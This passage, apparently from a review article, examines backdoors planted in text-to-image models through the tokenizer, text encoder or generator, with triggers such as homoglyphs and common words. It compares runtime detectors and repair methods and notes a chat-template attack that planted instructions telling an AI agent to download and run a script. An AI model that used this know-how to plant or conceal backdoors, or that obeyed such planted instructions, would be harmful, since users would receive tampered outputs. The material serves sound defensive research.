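The attacks in the cost table differ in method as well as location. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of location by attacking three parts of the same models with the same triggers and targets. It used the brand backdoors described earlier, such as "coffee" for Starbucks.

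The tokenizer attack changes no weights. It is code that looks for the trigger's token and inserts the brand's tokens next to it or in its place, much as if the user had typed the brand name. The other two attacks fine-tune either the text encoder or the image generator on 250 branded photographs per trigger.

They tested Stable Diffusion and two other image models, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF. A clean copy of CLIP then judged whether each image showed the brand, the ordinary subject or something else. The clean rates below follow from the increases that they report:

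| Model and text encoder | Clean model | Tokenizer attack | Text encoder attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (CLIP) | 14% | 47.2% | 87.9% | 75.7% |
| Kandinsky (CLIP) | 17% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepFloyd-IF (T5) | 22% | 87.5% | 71.4% | 66.8% |

Attacking the text encoder worked better than attacking the generator on all three models, which supports the case for the text route. But the lead was only about five percentage points on DeepFloyd-IF. The tokenizer attack did best on that model and, narrowly, on Kandinsky. Vice and colleagues infer that DeepFloyd-IF had already learned the brands from its training data. If so, an attacker only needs to get the brand's name into the prompt and gains nothing by changing the weights. However, Vice and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who reads the code can find the tokenizer attack.

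The success rates may be too high, because the classifier had only three options. When a captioning model described the same images, its captions named the brand much less often. For the text encoder attack on Stable Diffusion, 39.4% of captions named the brand, compared with the classifier's success rate of 87.9%. A short caption can leave out a small logo, so the real rate is probably between the two.

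The difference in training requirements also varied by model. On Stable Diffusion, the text encoder attack used 200 epochs and the generator attack 10,000. On Kandinsky both used 1,000, and on DeepFloyd-IF they used 6,000 and 10,000. DeepFloyd-IF's T5 encoder also needed a more powerful GPU than the CLIP encoders, so the text encoder isn't always a small part of the model that takes little compute to train.

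A backdoor in the text encoder may be less stealthy than one in the generator, because it can disturb clean prompts more. Vice and colleagues measured CLIP's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that images from clean prompts matched those prompts, before and after each attack. On Stable Diffusion, the confidence changed by 0.020 after the text encoder attack and 0.007 after the generator attack. On DeepFloyd-IF, it changed by 0.041 and 0.008. These changes are small, and on Kandinsky there was almost no difference between the two attacks.

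### What a victim would have to notice

Most users judge a model by its pictures, and these backdoors hardly change the overall quality of pictures from clean prompts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, EvilEdit raised FID by 0.13 and retraining the encoder raised it by 0.95, differences no user would notice by looking at a few images. But BadT2I raised FID by only 0.36 despite retraining the entire U-Net, so an attacker doesn't need the text route to keep the average picture looking normal.

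The prompt may not look suspicious either. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a program could scan prompts for non-Latin characters, but they expect this to fail when the trigger is an emoji or an acronym. It would also miss phrases such as "cool car" and "beautiful cat", and a filter can't flag every common adjective.

If the trigger is an ordinary word, users will still soon notice it unless the target fits the request, as a Starbucks logo fits a cup of coffee. In Vice and colleagues' tests, the classifier recognised either the requested subject or the brand in 87 to 99% of images. An image with only a logo would also count, so this doesn't prove that the subject always appeared.

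Testing is also difficult because a prompt has no single correct picture. If an image classifier mislabels a photo of a stop sign, a tester can easily see the mistake. But thousands of different pictures could fit the prompt "a dog on a beach", and a tester who sees a black dog can't tell from the picture whether a backdoor caused the colour.

Defences developed for classifiers don't transfer easily either. A trigger may control only part of the picture, and Zhai and colleagues point out that generating images takes a lot of computation.

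A prompt has no single correct image, which makes a backdoor in any part of an image generator harder to detect. The text encoder is easier to test in one respect, because it always gives the same vectors for the same prompt. A tester with a trusted copy of the encoder can compare the two encoders' embeddings for thousands of prompts without generating any images.

The route alone also doesn't determine how visible a backdoor is from inside the model. Zhai and colleagues compared how strongly trigger tokens changed neuron activity in several backdoored models. Triggers stood out more in a model with a retrained encoder than in models attacked with EvilEdit, which works through the conditioning pathway, or BadT2I, which retrains the generator.

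### Damage to clean prompts near the target

Chen and Zhu give the strongest evidence that an altered encoder doesn't behave normally on clean prompts. They used Struppek and colleagues' method to retrain the encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 so that a trigger would add the attribute "black and white photo". They then tested prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures without the trigger. The backdoor had damaged the style it was supposed to add, and "a black and white photo of a cat" could produce a cat in colour.

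To explain this, they define a prompt's drift as the difference between its embeddings in the backdoored and the clean encoder:

Δf(x) = f_backdoored(x) − f_clean(x)

For a prompt close to the target x₀, with δ as the small difference between the two, they approximate the drift as

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how quickly the drift changes as the prompt moves away from the target in each direction. Chen and Zhu argue that training barely moves the target but distorts the space around it to make room for the triggered prompts. In that case, Δf(x₀) is small, and prompts near the target drift mainly because of J.

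There is no direct way to take a derivative with respect to the words of a prompt, so they estimated the effect by swapping similar descriptions, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". For each prompt and its neighbours, they computed

g = average of ‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / ‖f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)‖

For example, if two prompts are 10 units apart in the clean encoder and their drifts differ by 2 units, the ratio is 0.2. A high ratio means that a small change in wording greatly changes how the backdoor moves the prompt. The ratios were higher for prompts about black-and-white photos than for neutral ones. The differences in drift also lay mostly along a few shared directions, which is what "low-rank" distortion means here. With "dog" as the target, the differences were spread over more directions.

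These measurements suggest that the damage is concentrated around the target, but the explanation is less certain. It assumes that the target hardly moves, yet the prompt that produced a coloured cat contains the target's exact words. A simpler possibility is that the training captions rarely mention black-and-white photos, so the utility loss, which is meant to preserve clean behaviour, does little to protect prompts for such photos.

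Chen and Zhu measure the size of the drift with a semantic drift score:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

The drift score is zero when both encoders give the prompt an embedding that points in the same direction. For the black-and-white backdoor, the average score was 9.43 times as high on 120 prompts that asked for that style as on 120 neutral prompts about the same subjects. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that added blur and 1.50 for one that added a dog. These ratios alone don't show how serious the drift is, because the embeddings of the neutral prompts hardly moved, and even nine times that drift may be harmless.

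The generated images are more informative. Chen and Zhu made them with both encoders from the same starting noise and used a clean copy of CLIP to measure how well each matched its prompt. In the worst cases, the score for black-and-white prompts fell by 0.10, or about a third, while the scores for neutral prompts stayed close to those of the clean model. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001).

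A general test can easily miss this damage. If 1% of the captions in a test asked for black-and-white photos and each lost the full 0.10, the average score would fall by only 0.001. Chen and Zhu make this argument about CLIP scores averaged over MS-COCO captions, but it applies at least as much to FID, which doesn't take the prompt into account.

The results for the dog backdoor are much weaker. Prompts about dogs showed no significant loss compared with unrelated prompts (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures also don't support their description of severe failures in the worst cases. Among the worst 5% of prompts, dog prompts lost at least 0.026 and unrelated prompts at least 0.023. Among the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse than the dog prompts.

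The damage also depends on how the attacker implants the backdoor. When Chen and Zhu used textual inversion instead of retraining the encoder, black-and-white prompts were almost unharmed. This suggests the damage comes from retraining the whole encoder, and a narrower edit might avoid much of it. They did not test EvilEdit or TWIST, so it is unclear whether either causes the same damage. Arad and colleagues' ReFACT edits harmed related prompts, but those prompts were close to the edited concept rather than to its replacement.

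The drift score isn't much use for detecting backdoors, because it requires a clean copy of the encoder, and anyone who has one can compare the weights directly. Without a clean copy, a tester would have to guess the target and write prompts about it. The study shows that a retrained encoder can harm people who never type the trigger, but they may not suspect a backdoor. A user who asks for a grayscale portrait and gets a colour one will probably blame the model's general unreliability.

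### Someone has to load the altered weights

All of these attacks fail if nobody uses the altered model. People who generate images through a company's online service don't choose the weights, so an attacker who uploads a file to a sharing site can't reach them unless the company uses that file. The main objection to calling these attacks easy is that the attacker still has to find victims, and faster editing doesn't help with that.

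Wang et al. and Struppek et al. assume that users will mistake an altered copy for the original because their names are similar. Li et al. point out that people do download text encoders from third parties, and that the three most popular on Civitai had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads. These figures show demand for such files, but not that an unknown uploader could get as many downloads.

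Lyu and colleagues consider LoRAs a more realistic way to spread a backdoor, because users don't have to replace their whole model. They note that popular LoRAs get hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads and that sharing platforms generally don't check them for backdoors. Users also expect a LoRA to change their pictures, so an odd result could seem less suspicious. But the attacker still has to make a LoRA that people want.

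In October 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported a mass impersonation of models on Hugging Face. People who thought they were running the language model Qwen2 were running a cryptocurrency miner. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. If people will load a file that isn't a model, some would probably load a working image model with a small change to its weights.

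### Known cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker planting a prompt-word backdoor in a shared image model. The known cases on model-sharing sites involve language models, text classifiers or malicious code.

The largest recent search, reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models, all of them language models, with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two of the model files contained a hidden Windows program that gave the attacker remote access. In the other three, the attacker had altered the chat template, a small program that prepares the conversation before the model processes it. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template secretly added instructions for an AI agent to download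 and run a script. Like the tokenizer attack in *BAGM*, this changes the text that reaches the model without changing the weights.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but one of the files was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

The scan doesn't show that public image models are free of backdoors. Düzgün looked for altered templates and hidden data, and the tool that cleans infected files leaves their weights unchanged. A file altered by EvilEdit would pass such a check because EvilEdit changes only the values of existing weights.

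There is one suspected case of a backdoor in the weights of a public model, though not an image model. Li and colleagues mention a toxic-comment classifier on Hugging Face that was downloaded more than 33,000 times in a month. Other researchers considered it likely to contain a backdoor, and found unusual, repetitive texts that made it give wrong answers. A hidden trigger could explain these errors, but so could an ordinary weakness in the classifier.

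AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers published a language model altered to insert false information on a public hub, where it looked just like the original. The demonstration shows that an altered model can be distributed this way, but not that criminals do it.

Criminals may have better options than a prompt-word backdoor. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in diffusers, a widely used library for running image models, that let a malicious repository run code on the computer of anyone who loaded it. An attacker could use such a flaw to take over the computer, whereas a prompt-word backdoor only changes pictures. The backdoor would appeal mainly to someone who wants to influence the pictures, such as an advertiser or a propagandist,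 and a few added logos are much less likely than cryptocurrency-mining software to lead to an investigation.

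## Detecting a triggered prompt while the model runs

A service that runs an altered image model may have no clean copy to compare it with, but it can check each prompt as it arrives. Detectors give each prompt a suspicion score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. A threshold that requires more suspicion flags fewer clean prompts by mistake but misses more triggers.

Researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 50 is no better than guessing. A detector can have a high AUROC and still work badly if nobody knows in advance where to set the threshold.

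### Attention maps that grow alike

Each token in a prompt has a cross-attention map, which shows how much weight each part of the image gives that token. For "a dog under an umbrella", the maps for "dog" and "umbrella" normally highlight different areas. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that the maps become much more alike when a trigger replaces the whole scene. They attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the other tokens to produce its own content. If the picture no longer contains a dog or an umbrella, the maps for those words have no separate areas to highlight.

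Their simpler test measures how far the maps differ from their average:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here Mᵢ is the map for token i, averaged over all denoising steps, M̄ is the average of the L tokens' maps, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If all the maps were identical, F would be zero. The test flags a prompt when F is below 2.5, a threshold based on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

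The second test also uses the pattern of similarities between the maps. It compresses each map to 20 numbers, computes how these vary together (their covariance matrix), and passes the result to a linear classifier. The classifier needs triggered prompts for training, so the defender must already have examples of similar attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on Struppek and colleagues' retrained encoder and on VillanDiffusion, an attack that trains a LoRA to produce a fixed picture. The triggers were new, but the two attacks were the same as in training. The norm test caught 97.8% of triggered prompts for the retrained encoder and 95.8% for VillanDiffusion. But only 66.1% of the prompts it flagged for VillanDiffusion contained a trigger. If there were equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, it flagged about half of the clean ones.

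The covariance test made fewer false alarms than the norm test. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was also higher, at 88.9% against 86.5%. The classifier's F1 score was only about 79% when it was trained on one attack and tested on the other.

Both tests need access to the U-Net's attention maps and a complete run of the model. The calculation itself takes about a hundredth of a second.

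T2IShield can also search for the trigger in a flagged prompt. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from each half as needed, and uses CLIP to compare the result with the original image. If one half produces a similar image, T2IShield repeats the search on that half until one token remains. If neither half does, it treats the alarm as false. The search achieved an F1 of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3080, compared with 14 seconds for generating one image.

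The search depends on one half of the prompt containing the whole trigger, and on the trigger determining most of the picture. Splitting the prompt between "beautiful" and "cat" would disable the trigger, and a backdoor that only adds a hat would leave the two pictures quite different.

### How attention changes between steps

Averaging the maps over all steps discards information about when they change. The same group used that information in a later detector, DAA, described in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DAA is based on the end marker after the prompt's last word. Attention moves from this marker to the important words fairly quickly in clean prompts but more slowly in triggered ones.

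The simpler version of DAA computes

D = Σₜ (change in the end marker's map − average change in the other tokens' maps)

A token's change is the norm of the difference between its attention maps at two consecutive steps, and the sum covers only a few steps near the start. A low D suggests that the prompt contains a trigger. The more elaborate version treats the maps as points in a network, with stronger links between similar maps. It uses a differential equation to model how linked points influence each other, then compares the end marker's rate of change with the average of the others.

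DAA needs access to the attention maps, but it can stop a run before the picture is finished. On an RTX 4090 it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield.

The elaborate version's AUROC was 99.8 for the retrained encoder and 97.5 for Zhang and colleagues' sentence-pattern trigger, but only 80.2 for EvilEdit and 61.3 for BadT2I with an object as the target. These figures are somewhat favourable to the detector, because Wang and colleagues removed triggered prompts that had failed to produce the target. They also chose the settings using other backdoors made with the same five attacks.

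An EvilEdit variant designed to avoid detection reduced the detector's AUROC only from 86.0 to 82.8, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%.

### Neuron activity when a token is missing

NaviT2I, the detector by Zhai, Li and colleagues, masks each token in turn and measures how much the model's neuron activity changes in the first denoising steps. It then adjusts this for how much the missing token changes the prompt's meaning, and flags the prompt if one token's adjusted score stands out from the rest. This description follows the summary in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

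The adjustment matters because removing "dog" from a prompt should change the picture considerably, while removing a zero-width space should change almost nothing. A large change in neuron activity after removing the space is therefore suspicious.

NaviT2I needs access to the model's neurons and has to run the model briefly for each token it masks. It sets its threshold from clean prompts alone, so the defender doesn't need examples of an attack.

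### Judging by the pictures

A customer of an online image service can't read attention maps or neurons. UFID, by Guan and colleagues, needs only the ability to send prompts and receive pictures. It makes several variations of a prompt, generates an image from each, and measures how similar the images are to one another. If the pictures stay alike although the prompt has changed, something other than the visible words may be controlling them. (Rewording a prompt to disable a trigger is a separate defence.)

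In Wang and colleagues' tests, UFID generated 15 images per prompt and took 47 seconds. How well it works also depends on the kind of target. *BlackMirror* shows that images from a fixed-picture backdoor stay similar when the rest of the prompt varies, while images from an object backdoor, such as one that turns dogs into cats, spread out because the rest of the scene can still change. In *BlackMirror*'s tests, UFID made no false alarms on VillanDiffusion but flagged 38 to 68% of clean prompts on the other attacks.

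BlackMirror's own method compares what the prompt asks for with what the picture shows. Suppose a user asks for "a cute dog on a blanket" and gets a cat on a blanket:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. The vision model does this several times, and the program keeps the objects that appear in at least half of its lists.
2. The blanket is in both lists, so the program considers it safe. The cat is new and the dog is missing, so both are suspicious.
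3. The program removes safe objects from the prompt and generates more pictures, five in the standard setting.
4. It asks the vision model whether each picture contains a cat, and whether it contains a dog. If the cat keeps appearing or the dog keeps failing to appear, the program flags the prompt.

The repetition is essential because image models often add things that aren't in the prompt. It reduced the share of clean prompts flagged from 93% to an average of 15%, while the method caught 95% of triggered prompts. The method runs similar checks for patches and styles.

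The reported percentages are consistent with about 50 test prompts per attack, although the paper describes 200, so differences of a few points mean little. The method also can't distinguish a planted association from one the model learned in ordinary training. If a clean model nearly always adds a window to pictures of kitchens, the window will also persist in the repeated test.

### Departures from normal behaviour

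Two detectors from 2026 use clean prompts to learn how the model normally behaves, then flag prompts that make it behave differently. Both need access to the model's internal calculations but no examples of triggered prompts.

The detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, SET, disturbs the cross-attention layers and measures their response. It multiplies the attention scores S by a number λ before the softmax:

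R(λ) = softmax(λS)V

For example, if two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, they normally receive 73% and 27% of the weight. With λ = 0.2 the split is 55% to 45%, and with λ = 10 nearly all the weight goes to the first token. SET uses five values of λ between 0.2 and 20, and measures the average squared difference between R(λ) and the normal output R(1) during the first five denoising steps. A small network trained on 1,000 clean prompts maps these differences to a point, and SET flags the prompt if that point lies too far from the centre of the clean prompts' points.

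To support the method, Li and colleagues prove that, close to λ = 1, the average response of each group of prompts grows as Γ(λ − 1)², so the two groups differ if their values of Γ differ. The result is correct, but it assumes this difference in Γ, which the detector depends on. It also applies only near λ = 1, whereas SET uses values far from 1. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

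SET's average AUROC over five attacks was 95.1, against 86.0 for the better version of DAA in the same tests. It scored 92.9 on the sentence-pattern trigger and 83.4 on EvilEdit. But its threshold worked much less well on these two attacks, with about 65% accuracy on each, where guessing would give 50%. In the EvilEdit test, every triggered prompt was about a cat, while the clean prompts covered many subjects, so a detector could raise its score just by recognising cats.

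The other detector, NDDL, leaves the run undisturbed and tries to predict it. Li and colleagues, who also tested detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5, summarise each denoising step with measurements of the attention, the half-finished picture and the predicted noise. A network trained on clean prompts predicts each step's summary r from the previous one. The error is

Eₜ = ‖rₜ₊₁ − predicted rₜ₊₁‖² / d

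where d is the number of measurements. The program averages the error over short stretches of the run and uses the largest average as the score. A brief disturbance could disappear in an average over all 50 steps.

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL's accuracy was between 96.8% and 99.0% for five attacks. All three kinds of measurement seem necessary. For BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% with attention alone, 89.8% with attention and the half-finished picture, and 99.0% with all three. NDDL worked best in the middle of the run and worst at the start, whereas DAA and SET worked best in the early steps. A trigger can evidently affect attention before it has much effect on the picture.

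NDDL also looks for the trigger by replacing each word with words such as "the" or "with" and checking whether the score falls. It found every token of the trigger in 98.5% of prompts with a multi-word trigger and in 89.2% of prompts where the trigger was the sentence "I like this photo." On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has joint attention, it detected the retrained-encoder attack with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID.

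Li and colleagues also tested an attack and a detector from *STEDiff* by Pan and colleagues (2026), which shares its short title with the paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier. The attack reduces the time and memory needed to implant a backdoor, and its trigger is the odd phrase "A Object:". The detector uses two signs that Li and colleagues call weight enrichment and temporal anisotropy. These seem to mean that a backdoor's effects are concentrated in certain weights and spread unevenly over the denoising steps.

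*STEDiff*'s detector reached 98.0% accuracy on EvilEdit and 99.3% on BadT2I, about the same as NDDL. It did worst on the attack from its own paper, with 89.3% on v1.5 and 83.3% on SDXL. Li and colleagues describe it as a way to tell altered models from clean ones, but they score it on individual prompts and don't explain how they adapted it.

### The same attacks, different verdicts

Chen and colleagues ran three of these detectors, including both versions of T2IShield, on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each one flagged. The clean model has no backdoor, so every flag in its row is a false alarm:

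| Model | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 9.76 | 18.65 | 11.41 | 5.39 |
| Retrained encoder | 68.60 | 67.50 | 83.67 | 69.85 |
| EvilEdit | 22.19 | 37.00 | 35.20 | 10.80 |
| BadT2I | 96.00 | 46.50 | 13.60 | 7.40 |
| Personalisation | 100 | 28.50 | 36.40 | 27.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.00 | 85.76 | 96.70 | 68.51 |
| Sentence pattern | 82.95 | 25.70 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

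A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector flags prompts on a clean model. NaviT2I flags 22.19% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts, but it also flags 9.76% of prompts on a model with no backdoor. It detects nearly all of BadT2I's triggered prompts, while T2IShield flags them only slightly more often than it flags prompts on the clean model. Detectors generally catch triggers defined by meaning, such as SemBD's, less often than other triggers.

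These figures come from an attack's developers, who benefit if detectors look weak. T2IShield reports higher rates for its own tests on the retrained encoder, 97.8% for the norm test and about 86% for the covariance test. The near-perfect scores mentioned earlier, which NaviT2I reports for its own method, aren't directly comparable because they don't depend on a threshold.

Chen and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate table, they report 88.3% accuracy for NaviT2I on the retrained encoder, with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. But if it caught only 68.6% of the triggered prompts, its accuracy could be at most 84.3%, even with no false alarms. For the sentence pattern, they report 49.5% accuracy. If NaviT2I caught 82.95% of the triggered prompts, as in the table above, that would mean false alarms on about 84% of clean prompts. The two tables must come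 from different tests or different thresholds.

Tests by other groups don't settle the matter. For EvilEdit, the reported accuracies are:

| Test by | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield | The testers' own detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 54.3% | 45.5% | 54.0–55.5% | None |
| Li and colleagues (SET) | 61.2% | 51.8% | 42.4–49.7% | 65.1% |
| *BlackMirror* | 72% | 64% | 35% | 88% |
| Li and colleagues (NDDL) | 94.8% | 62.5% | 85.3% | 98.5% |

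The *BlackMirror* row is calculated from its detection and false-alarm rates, giving clean and triggered prompts equal weight. In each of the three tests that a detector's developers ran, their own method did better than the others in the table.

The tests used different prompts, and the backdoors may also have differed in strength. EvilEdit's success rate varied greatly when other groups tried to reproduce it, and an edit that badly distorts the model should be easier to detect than one that barely changes it. NaviT2I's figures of 94.8% and 54.3% could both be correct for each group's models, but neither is a safe estimate for a model from an unknown attacker.

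Thresholds are another source of disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, T2IShield's norm test had an AUROC of 94.1 for the sentence pattern but an F1 of only 0.7%. The triggered prompts had lower values of F than most clean ones, but almost none fell below the threshold of 2.5. A defender who had seen this attack could have moved the threshold, but would otherwise have missed nearly every triggered prompt.

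### Why a formula edit leaves a weaker signal

EvilEdit was harder to detect than the retrained encoder in most of the tests, partly because it changes less of the prompt. A whole-prompt trigger in a retrained encoder overrides everything else the user wrote, which produces the signs that T2IShield and UFID were designed to detect.

EvilEdit redirects only one phrase. When it turns the cat in "a beautiful cat under an umbrella" into a zebra, the word "umbrella" keeps nearly the same keys and values. The umbrella still has its own area in the picture, and replacing the word with "tree" still produces a tree. Inside the U-Net, the run looks much like one for an ordinary prompt requesting a zebra under an umbrella.

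This doesn't explain why NaviT2I detects BadT2I so easily, since that attack also leaves most of the picture unchanged. The difference is probably that BadT2I's trigger is a zero-width space, so any effect it has on the picture is suspicious. "Beautiful" and "cat" are real words that should affect the picture, and their normal effect can hide part of the backdoor's.

BlackMirror should have less difficulty with EvilEdit, because a zebra in place of a cat is a clear mismatch regardless of how the backdoor produced it. It caught 86% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts, with false alarms on 10% of clean ones.

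### One triggered prompt in 10,000

Most of these tests use equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but a real service would see far more clean ones. Suppose it receives a million prompts a day, one in 10,000 contains a trigger, and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 10%, close to NaviT2I's rate on the clean model. If it catches 96% of triggers, as NaviT2I did for BadT2I, the daily totals are:

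| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 96 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 99,990 |

Only about one alarm in 1,040 comes from a triggered prompt. If the detector catches 22% of triggered prompts, as NaviT2I did for EvilEdit, this falls to about one in 4,500. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse a tenth of ordinary requests.

A larger share of alarms would be real if the trigger were a common word. If one prompt in 100 contained the trigger, about one alarm in 11 would be real, but the number of false alarms would hardly decrease.

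A second check would remove some false alarms, but not enough. If BlackMirror checked every flagged prompt and its errors were independent of the first detector's, its 15% false-alarm rate would still leave about 15,000 false alarms a day. T2IShield's search for the trigger takes 39 seconds per prompt and would occupy about 46 graphics cards around the clock.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Current tests are too small to show that a detector is this good. A detector that raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day.

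The alarms are more useful when counted for each phrase. If 100 prompts a day contain "beautiful cat" and the detector flags 22 of them, that is about twice as many as the false-alarm rate predicts. Among tens of thousands of phrases, a few would be flagged this often by chance, and some harmless phrases may always cause more alarms than others. But the service would have a short list of phrases to test on the model, instead of 100,000 prompts to investigate.

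## Checking and repairing a suspect model

Blocking flagged prompts leaves the backdoor in the model. Someone who has downloaded a suspect model can also examine its weights, replace part of it, clean prompts before the model reads them, or try to remove the backdoor. The choice depends largely on whether they have a trusted copy of the original model.

### Comparing the file with the official release

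The quickest check is to compare the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash of the official release. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a match rules out any tampering since the release. The official hash has to come from a trustworthy source, which is difficult for Stable Diffusion v1.5 because Runway took down its original page.

A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, because people often convert models to a lower precision or another file format, which changes the hash but hardly affects the pictures. After a mismatch, the tester can compare the weights one matrix at a time and ignore differences as small as rounding errors. The remaining differences suggest how the attacker worked. EvilEdit changes only the key and value projections, and TWIST changes a single matrix in the text encoder. Retraining the text encoder changes weights throughout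 the encoder but not in the U-Net.

Comparing a model's hash with the official version's doesn't work for community fine-tunes. Their makers change the weights for legitimate reasons, such as teaching the model an anime style, so the only official version is the maker's own. If the maker planted a backdoor, the hash will still match.

The base model is still useful if the tester looks at what the differences do. In an appendix, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TOKENSCANNER*, subtracted the clean key and value projections from those of backdoored models, leaving the changes ΔW_k and ΔW_v. For each token in a prompt, with embedding h, they computed

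‖ΔW_k h‖ × ‖ΔW_v h‖

and took the median over the cross-attention layers. A high score means that the changes strongly affect that token's key and value. For altered text encoders, they measured how far the token's embedding had moved. A prompt gets the score of its highest-scoring token, and the method flags it if it scores higher than 95% of ordinary captions.

This method caught 99.6% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts and falsely flagged 6.2% of clean ones. It caught every triggered prompt for SemBD and for both kinds of retrained encoder. On the same prompts, NaviT2I, which doesn't use the clean weights, caught 32.2% for EvilEdit and 27.6% for SemBD.

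These results are better than a tester could expect for a fine-tune, because the backdoor was the only difference between those models and the originals. Lyu and colleagues' backdoored LoRAs are a harder test because they also teach a legitimate subject. The method caught only 69.0% of triggered prompts for their object LoRAs and 75.6% for their style LoRAs. Liu and Zhang explain that the words for the legitimate subject also produced strong responses. But legitimate changes don't always mask a backdoor, since the method caught every triggered prompt for PoisonLoRA, another attack that hides backdoors in useful LoRAs.

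### Replacing the text encoder

A tester who can't judge the whole model may still be able to replace its text encoder. Stable Diffusion v1's developers trained the U-Net with a fixed CLIP encoder, so a clean copy of that encoder fits any model that still uses it. Replacing the encoder removes a backdoor in it, whether the attacker retrained the whole encoder or edited one layer. It doesn't remove EvilEdit or SemBD backdoors, because those attacks alter projections in the U-Net.

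Replacing the text encoder with a clean one should remove a backdoor whose altered weights are all in the encoder, though there appears to be no published test of this as a repair. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues' two-part attack, whose fixed cartoon did not appear when they used a clean encoder with the altered generator. The replacement also helps locate a backdoor, because if a suspected trigger still works with a clean encoder, the cause is in the U-Net.

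Replacing the text encoder does more damage when the maker of a fine-tune has also trained it. The replacement discards part of what the model learned, and the U-Net may have adapted to the trained encoder's output. Models with several text encoders need clean copies of all of them. On FLUX.1, for example, an altered T5 encoder determined the picture even though CLIP was clean.

The tester could also restore the original key and value projections. This would remove EvilEdit's changes completely, but in a fine-tuned model it would also discard legitimate training. It is unknown how much image quality would drop.

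### Cleaning the characters in a prompt

If the trigger is an unusual character, a program can remove it before the prompt reaches the model. Unicode normalisation, a standard procedure, converts different ways of writing a character to a single form. One version turns a full-width ｏ into an ordinary o. Another splits ô into an o and a separate circumflex, which the program can then delete.

Normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic or Greek о into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. It also doesn't remove the zero-width space. Wang and colleagues used eight character triggers for the retrained encoder when they tested T2IShield's repair method. Normalising the text and deleting accents would remove three of them (á, å and õ), but not the other five, which are Cyrillic, Greek or Armenian letters and include the Cyrillic о from the original attack.

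Catching homoglyph triggers requires a list of look-alike characters. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary that maps foreign characters to the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters. Struppek and colleagues had pointed out that people can't see a homoglyph, but Chew, Lu and colleagues object that a program can easily detect one.

Cleaning prompts this way harms people who write in other languages. A dictionary like this would change the о in "кот", the Russian word for "cat", and give the tokenizer a spelling that doesn't exist in Russian. Deleting accents turns the Spanish "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato). Chew and colleagues did not measure this harm. It matters less for early Stable Diffusion, whose encoder was trained mostly on English captions, than for models such as Qwen-Image, whose language model can process many languages.

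A narrower rule would replace foreign letters only in words that mix scripts. It would correct "bоat" with a Cyrillic о and leave "кот" unchanged, but it would miss an emoji or a foreign letter by itself. Any filter also has to run after the last tool that edits the prompt, since a malicious tool could otherwise insert the character again.

Character filters work against character triggers, however the attacker implanted the backdoor. For example, they can stop a Cyrillic о from activating a backdoor in a retrained encoder, or an ô from activating a TWIST backdoor.

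### Rewording the prompt

For triggers made of ordinary words, Chew and colleagues also reword the prompt. After replacing homoglyphs, their program swaps some words for synonyms or translates them, so that "white cat" might become "white gato". It then adds small spelling mistakes, such as "beautful car". They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two triggers for each of three attacks:

| Attack | Trigger | Success without the defence | Success with it |
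|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained encoder | Odia letter | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained encoder | Armenian letter | 100% | 0% |
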